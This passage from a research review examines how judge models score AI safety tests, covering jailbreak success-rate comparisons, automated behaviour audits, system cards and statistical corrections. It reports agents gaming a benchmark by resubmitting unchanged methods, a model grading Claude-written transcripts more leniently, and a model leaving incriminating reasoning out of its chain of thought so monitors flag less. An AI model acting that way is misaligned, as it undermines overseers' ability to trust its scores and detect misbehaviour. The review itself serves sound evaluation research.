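Phi-3.5-mini caught 65% of harmful replies as a judge, which raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.46%. Qwen2.5-3B caught 6%, which raises the limit to about 5%. A tester using Qwen2.5-3B would need about 17,000 attempts without a flag to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's recall on the tested system is the same as in the validation study, which could easily be false. Suppose a judge catches all bluntly harmful advice but misses harm spread through an otherwise helpful answer, and 65% of the harmful replies in its validation set are blunt. If a developer trains a model until the judge flags nothing, the remaining failures may all be subtle ones. The judge's recall on that model would then be zero, and no number of clean results would put an upper limit on the rate of harmful replies. The same can happen if the judge and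 the tested model both fail to recognise some type of harm.

Human review helps most if it includes replies that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. If a person read a random 300 of the 1,000 replies, missed nothing and found none harmful, that alone would set an upper limit of 1% on the share of harmful replies, compared with 5% from the weakest judge's verdicts on all 1,000.

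Gao shows that people can also deliberately mislead judge models, so a judge's error rate on ordinary replies may not apply when someone has an interest in the result.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison between two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

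Their example of incoherence is a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack had one reply per request. The new one had 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98.$$

The new attack could therefore have scored much higher without being better on any single try. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each undisguised request 50 times and counted a success if any reply was harmful. The success rate was 83%, not far below the 88% that another team had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although the two teams used different judges.

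Repeated attempts also increase the effect of a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random. In a test with one reply per request, about 1% of requests will be wrongly counted as successful attacks. If the test instead collects 392 replies per request and counts a single flag as a success, that figure rises to about 98%, which makes the score useless as a measure of the model's safety.

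Even when the counting rule is the same, the judge may make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful replies in 50% of attempts. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens, for instance, if it correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but flags 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the scores comparable, because misses lower a score and false alarms raise it.

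In figures from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer when the rule-based judge scores it and much less safe when ChatGPT does. Almost all of the change is in Haiku's score, so the two judges must have treated some feature of its replies very differently. The figures don't show which judge was right. Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with Claude 2.1, which responded safely in an unusual way. Their rule-based and GPT-4 judges often labeled these safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

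A comparison can also be misleading if some of the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. If a judge counts every helpful reply as a successful attack, a model will look dangerous for answering ordinary questions.

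Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining harmful behaviour before the test, then reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

### New attacks and new models

The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of the replies in Gao's test. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on new combinations of attack and model. The study used 100 harmful requests, five attack methods and four models, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. It then tested four judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Averaged over the whole study, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

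The way the team chose the replies explains part of this. People labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which almost any judge would get right, and kept the harmless replies that judges were most likely to get wrong. The result therefore means that a second judge was little help in finding StrongREJECT's false alarms, but it doesn't mean that judges do no better than chance on a normal set of test outputs. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the labelled replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages.)

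Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. The annotators counted a reply as harmful if the model showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that counted only usable instructions as harmful would disagree with them even if it read every reply correctly. The DICES ratings show that people also disagree with each other about what is harmful.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some types of request, the four judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. This fits the evidence that panels of judges share many errors.

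The judge's mistakes changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues adjusted each rate for the judge's precision. They suggest collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting it as a success, so that a single false alarm is less likely to decide the result.

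A smaller benchmark includes only the 41 types of request that judges handle best, on which average accuracy is 70%. This selection makes scores more reliable but narrows what they measure. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, for example, dropping the hard cases makes the scores less informative about propaganda.

### Automated behaviour audits

Some failures, such as deceiving a user, may appear only during a longer conversation. Developers look for them with automated behaviour audits, in which an auditor model plays the user and steers the tested model through a scenario, then a judge model grades the transcript. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way and scores 38 aspects of behaviour by default.

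An audit will miss a failure if the auditor never creates the situation that provokes it, however accurate the judge is. It can also miss a failure that does occur, if the judge doesn't recognise it in the transcript.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose a way to validate comparative audit scores without human labels. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that must choose between models without a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. They tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. SimpleAudit's judge grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool converts the average to a score out of 100.

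They first checked whether the score responds to a known difference in safety by comparing ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. With the more capable auditors and judges, a random run of an ordinary model had an 89% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a random run of its altered copy.

Next, they measured how much the scores depended on the tested model, the auditor and the judge. For each factor they calculated

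$$\text{partial } \eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to the factor}}{\text{variation due to the factor} + \text{unexplained variation}}.$$

The result was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These are not shares of one total, so they needn't add up to 1. The audits were also repeated to check that the scores were stable. For the ordinary models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points of it.

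Petri also passed these checks. Its "concerning" score separated the ordinary and altered models more than 99% of the time, so at least one of Petri's 38 scores can detect the difference. Some of the others failed, often because they measure something unrelated to safety.

Nobody should use an audit to compare models if it can't tell a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that has lost the ability to refuse. But a judge that only counted refusals could also pass this test. Most buyers have to choose between two models that both refuse obvious requests and differ in subtler ways, and near-perfect separation in the easy case doesn't show that the audit can rank those models correctly.

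The variance analysis has a similar gap. It has separate terms for the tested model, the auditor and the judge, but no interaction term like the one Rahmani and colleagues used for search systems, so it can't detect a judge that is unusually harsh on one model. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the judges disagreed about the level of the scores and how much about their order. The analysis also used only versions of Qwen3.5 as tested models, auditors and judges, so it couldn't show whether a judge favours models from its own family.

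The results on severe failures bear more directly on claims that a model has no such failures. Of the conversations that GPT-5 had put in one of the two most serious categories, the smallest judge gave 44% a mild or passing grade. The two largest of the smaller judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded them again. Because GPT-5's grades were the standard, these figures show how well the smaller judges imitate GPT-5 and would leave out any failure that it also overlooked.

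The choice of auditor affected comparisons between models more than the choice of judge did. A weak auditor didn't push the models hard enough to expose their faults. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the ordinary models did so badly that the differences between them nearly disappeared. An auditor that is good at finding failures can therefore still rank models poorly.

Gautam and colleagues compared two model series, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and failed severely in 15.3% of conversations, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But in the scenarios about language, Borealis's severe failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher. The team recommends reporting such differences by category, along with the auditor and judge, instead of calling one model safer.

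### Does a different test agree?

A real safety improvement should also show up in a test that the developer didn't use to produce it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. The team used a separate benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then ran Petri audits that it hadn't used in the selection. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit, which is much better evidence of a real improvement than the benchmark scores alone.

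The separate test was necessary because each reported benchmark score was the best of roughly 150, so it could be high partly by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score would be about 2.6 points too high. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The team monitored 1,601 of the agents' work sessions and excluded the 2.4% that involved this or another form of cheating.

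Two tests can also disagree. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed suspicious examples from a set of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers in a multiple-choice test, but Petri audits showed little advantage over using all the data. The filtering may have changed how the models answer multiple-choice questions without changing how they behave in conversation, or the audits may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small improvement. In either case, the multiple-choice result alone doesn't show that the models are safer in general.

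### Who grades whom in system cards?

Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model, and much of the grading in them is automatic. A major reason is that people couldn't read all the material in time to act on it. Anthropic samples episodes at every step of a model's training to look for cheating, and OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour. Gautam and colleagues report that Petri's developers value it for quickly finding a wide range of behaviours for people to review, and that they consider its scores more informative for comparisons than as absolute levels.

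Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes several roles for older Claude models. In tests with long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. Claude Opus 4.8 checks training transcripts for cheating and for signs that the model is thinking about how it will be graded. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. It called the draft accurate but noted that the draft's list of blind spots in the automated audit omitted some known gaps.

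When one Claude model assesses another, the two may share errors. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first Anthropic model to do so since Opus 4.7. The graders described above were older models, so this doesn't show that their grades were lenient. This bias would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to grade later Claude models.

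People check some of this work. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in each area of risk and found that in long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Outside companies also tested the model, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to get it to help reproduce known software attacks and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that its policy allowed each request. Yet four of the sessions ended with a working attack, after the testers used a weaker model for the critical steps. A judge that read one exchange at a time would find no harm in these sessions, while one that considered the final result might count four failures.

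Some tests avoid this problem by observing the outcome directly. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an attacking model tries to reach a concrete goal in an isolated environment with the tested model's help, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. This works only when a program can verify the harmful outcome, and no similar check exists for whether a reply encourages an eating disorder.

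The testing company Gray Swan has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, providing some outside scrutiny. In one test, its automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 harmful or sensitive questions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares Anthropic's reporting with OpenAI's and Google's. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but did not test the models.

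### Claims in system cards

Anthropic's figures for single harmful requests illustrate how the definition of harm affects a safety score. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies were harmless, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the specific request and then add related practical details. In one case, it refused to give a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely.

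Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative", because it wants to see a wide range of possible failures, and says that many of the flagged replies actively discouraged drug use. A public-health worker might consider some of them good advice. If the judge accepted harm reduction, both models would score higher, and Fable 5.1 would probably gain more because it gives such replies more often. Strict grading is sensible for finding problems, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often the model causes harm. The comparison also depends on the setting. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%.

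Comparing a model's safety score with its predecessor's requires the same judge and the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores in different cards are generally not comparable, because the company changes its policies, graders and datasets over time. The card therefore reports new scores for older models beside those for GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of test items can favour the new model, Astra. OpenAI built one test from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and another from prompts that attacking models had designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. A test built from a model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage, so a new model with different weaknesses would look safer even if it failed equally often in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores on the jailbreak test are expected. To check whether Astra's robustness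 extends further, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce training data.

Changes in the tested model can also affect how much a monitor catches. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that the difference was this large, and other tests in the card found Astra better behaved. Still, the number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

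Claims that a behaviour was not found have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategic deception. A model that deceived people well might also deceive the monitor, so this evidence is weakest for skilled deception, which would matter most. A few days after publishing its card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

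The number of tests also limits what a safety score can show. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, the company runs 2,300 audit sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios. If none of those sessions showed a certain failure and the judge missed nothing, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.13% of sessions, or somewhat higher because sessions based on the same scenario aren't independent. At that rate, a model could still fail 1,300 times in a million similar conversations. Ordinary use should provoke fewer failures than an audit designed to find them, but it also includes situations that no scenario covers. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of audit sessions to measure well.

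## Can a small set of human labels correct the score?

People can't read every reply in a large safety test, but they can usually label a few hundred. If a judge model has graded the same replies, the labels show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. An evaluator can then correct the judge's overall score for the replies nobody read.

### Correcting for known error rates

The classical correction comes from medicine. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the true frequency of a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. Their formula needs the test's sensitivity and specificity. For a judge of harmful output, sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. Then

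$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a system's replies as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25/0.60, or 41.7%. The judge wrongly flagged about 3% of all replies and missed harmful replies that made up nearly 15%.

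*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to judge models and estimates both error rates from human labels. The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the measured rate. An error of 1 point becomes 1.7 points if J is 0.6, and 10 points if J is 0.1.

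### When the judge misses more from one system

Suppose a second system is equally harmful, but its harmful replies are subtler and the judge catches only 35% of them. The judge flags 17.5% of this system's replies. If the evaluator reuses the first system's sensitivity of 0.65, the formula adjusts 17.5% to 20.8%, and the second system looks half as harmful as the first. The correction widens the false gap between the systems from 12.5 to 20.8 percentage points. With the right sensitivity for each system, the formula gives 41.7% for both.

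Reusing error rates saves labels but assumes that the rates hold for the new data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. A check on 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The check didn't include any pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the study calls its assumption that the rates also hold for those pairs "plausible but untested".

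*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real data in which correcting the scores made the comparison less accurate. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the new interval ranged from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

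An evaluator can check whether J differs between systems, as Fiedler recommends, but finding no significant difference is little evidence that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, where Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, the difference in J was not statistically significant. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. The check also needs human labels for every system, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared correction attractive.

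A scorer's overall accuracy won't reveal such differences either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared how often six models made unsupported claims under six kinds of prompt when asked about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. The automatic scorer combined fixed rules with a judge model. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, it had an overall F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would consider good, but its false-alarm rate was 2.6% for one kind of prompt and 33.3% for another.

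Crayton then scored 300 matched cases with both the automatic scorer and the reference labels. Telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the measured rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points with the automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points with the reference labels, which was not distinguishable from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both methods.

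The false-alarm rates come from few cases (1 of 38 and 7 of 21), and the prompts did not differ significantly in an overall test. The reference labels came from another model, Mistral Large 3, so the study shows that two automatic methods disagree but not which one is right. The study compared prompts rather than systems, but the arithmetic is the same. Crayton also tried the classical correction with separate error rates for each prompt. With only 48 labelled responses per prompt, one corrected difference of 3.2 points had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

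### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures the judge's average error directly on a random sample and subtracts it. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's score for a reply and $s$ the human one. If the judge scores $N$ replies and people also score a separate random sample of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

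In the example, the judge flags 30% of the first system's replies. On the labelled sample, the human rate should be about 11.7 percentage points higher than the judge's, which brings the estimate to 41.7%. The judge flags 17.5% of the second system's replies, and the gap in its labelled sample should be 24.2 points, which again gives 41.7%. The two estimates match because each system's own sample measures how much the judge misses.

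The method is unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, guesses, or gets everything backwards. The first sum adds the judge's average score and the second subtracts it, so on average only the human score remains.

A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$ wherever they appear. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate is just the average human label, and if it is 1, it is the formula above. The best weight depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's scores and the human ones. With that weight and an unlimited supply of judge scores, the variance falls to

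$$(1-r^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}.$$

If the correlation $r$ is 0.6, the variance falls by 36%, so 200 human labels are worth about 312. For a rate near 50%, that narrows the margin of error from about 6.9 points to 5.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the 200 labels would be worth only 220, and at 0.9 about 1,050. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) explains that the factor $1-r^2$ limits how much predictions can help estimate an average, so a better statistical method can't exceed that limit without other information.

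For the two systems in the example, $r$ is 0.65 and 0.39. Combining the judge's scores with 200 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 343 human labels alone would give for the first system, but only 236 for the second. The judge still misses subtle harm, which makes the estimates less precise but no longer distorts the comparison.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the classical correction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used each method to estimate Claude Opus 4's win rate against each of three rivals from a random 10% of the human votes. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the classical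 correction.

Those results favour PPI++ but show little benefit from the judges. With 41 to 49 human votes per comparison, the votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges also seemed to make different errors with different rivals. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 74% of the time when they preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude, but 44% when they preferred Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from about 25 votes, so part of the difference may be chance.

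Prediction-powered inference needs labels for every system, whereas the classical formula can reuse one system's labels for another if the judge's error rates are stable. Fiedler shows that the two methods' advantages can't be combined, because prediction-powered inference stays unbiased with labels from a different system only when $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it the same as the classical correction.

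An unbiased method can still be far off on a single sample. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. The labelled questions may have suited Gemma better than the rest did. With a judge this poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels, so its estimate depends heavily on which questions happened to be labelled.

### The limit for frontier models

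The systems that most need evaluation are often the newest and best, and the available judges may be no better than they are. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

The proof assumes that each score is binary, right or wrong, and that people label a random sample. It also requires the judge to agree with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly. The limit applies to every unbiased correction that uses only the scores and doesn't model which questions are hard.

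An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the answers. The system and the judge then each make 100 mistakes. If the judge catches 60 of the system's 100 wrong answers, it misses 40, so its other 60 mistakes must be right answers that it flagged as wrong. The judge always flags as many right answers as wrong ones, so only half of its flags are correct. With a less accurate judge, fewer than half would be.

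The squared correlation is the product of two differences:

$$r^2 = \big[P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{flag}) - P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{no flag})\big]\times\big[P(\text{flag}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{flag}\mid\text{right})\big].$$

If only half of the flags are right, the first bracket is at most one half. The second is at most 1, so $r^2$ is at most one half and each label is worth at most $1/(1-0.5)$, or two. In the example, $r^2$ is about 0.24, so each label is worth only about 1.3. The condition that the judge is right at least half the time is needed because a judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative once the evaluator reversed its verdicts.

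If a judge is no more accurate than the new frontier model it evaluates, an evaluator who would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges often reduced the number of labels needed by well under a factor of two. The reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

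In safety tests, the limit can apply even to a very accurate judge. If 98% of a system's replies are harmless, the limit applies unless the judge is more than 98% accurate. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% and the judge has the HarmBench classifier's error rates from the test of jailbreak judges described earlier. Then $r^2$ would be about 0.09, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores would give only as precise an estimate as 220 human labels alone.

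High agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a judge marks a random 95% of its answers correct. The judge agrees with people on 90.5% of answers and estimates the system's accuracy perfectly, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. An evaluator who didn't already know that the judge was unbiased would need as many human labels as without it.

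The saving in human labels can be larger if judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has an expert's reference answer. Dorner and colleagues calculate that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, each human label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge. The saving is also larger for weaker systems, which many applications use because they are cheap.

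### Extensions

Most comparisons concern the difference between two systems' scores, not each score separately. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this difference in machine translation. The saving in human labels then depends on whether the metric's preference between two translations matches people's preference for each sentence or paragraph. A metric could correlate well with human scores just because some passages are hard for every system, and it would then save few labels in the comparison. But a metric that consistently preferred the worse translation would save labels, because the weight $\lambda$ can be negative.

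*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges with different prices. A cheap judge might grade everything, an expensive one a smaller sample, and people a smaller one still. The expensive judge's scores then correct the cheap judge's, and the human scores correct the expensive judge's. The method calculates how many times to use each judge, alone or together with others, for a given budget. It relies mainly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as it grows. The calculation needs an initial estimate of how the judges' scores correlate with one another and with human scores.

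Rankings from human votes raise another problem, because leaderboards often choose the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes, for instance to separate two close models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the leaderboard would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance.

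Their method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations. But they also prove that a leaderboard with an imperfect judge must keep choosing some comparisons at random, or its margins of error are no longer guaranteed to be valid. More precision is needed. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were compatible with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, estimate a new model's human score without any human labels for it. They measure how far an automatic rater's scores were from past models' human scores, and assume the new model's gap will be similar. If the rater gives a new model a win rate of 55%, and nearly all past models had human win rates between 2 points below and 3 points above the rater's figure, the estimate is roughly 53% to 58%.

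They tested this on 73 Arena models by hiding each model's human votes in turn. Intervals designed to contain the human win rate at least 90% of the time contained it for all 73 models. Their median width was 6.7 points, so they can place a model roughly but are often too wide to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. Treating the automatic votes as human ones gave intervals that contained the human win rate for only 19% of models.

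The guarantee requires the models to be exchangeable, meaning that the rater's errors on the new model could just as well have been its errors on any of the old ones. A model trained to please that rater would violate this assumption, and one with an unfamiliar style might too. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new model departs from the old ones, but an evaluator can't measure the departure without human labels. The guarantee also holds only on average over models, so reliability for a particular model could be below 90%. Their test was easier than real use, because the "past" models for each hidden model included some released after it.

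*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) also predicts scores for models without human labels. Its method learns a small number of underlying skills from many automatic ratings, then uses about 10% of the human labels to learn how people value those skills. It assumes that the same few skills explain both the automatic and the human ratings, so it could miss a weakness that people notice but no automatic rater does.

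### What the human labels have to provide

All these corrections need labelled examples that represent the rest, but evaluators often send the replies that the judge flagged or had difficulty scoring to people for labelling. This helps find failures, but it can distort a correction. Under Crayton's neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive verdicts were right in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Using the hard cases to correct a score would therefore remove far too many positives.

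When harm is rare, a purely random sample contains few harmful replies. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 200 would contain about four. An evaluator can include more of the suspicious replies, provided that every reply, including those the judge passed, has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation weights the labels accordingly.

Each system also needs its own human labels. An evaluator can switch to a new judge without collecting more labels by running it on the replies people have already labelled, but a new version of the system produces new replies, which need new labels. If two systems have rates near 42% and are tested on independent samples, measuring the difference between them to within 5 points would take about 750 labels per system. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human labels would reduce that to about 480 per system. Testing both systems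 on the same prompts may reduce it further.

The correction moves the score towards whatever the human labels measure. For the DICES conversations, prediction-powered inference could give an unbiased estimate of the unsafe rate according to either the experts or the majority of ordinary raters, and the two estimates would be 26 points apart. If the evaluation is supposed to measure expert opinion, crowdworkers' labels only approximate it. Dorner and colleagues' limit then applies to crowdworkers as it does to a judge model, so if they are no more accurate than the system they grade, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.
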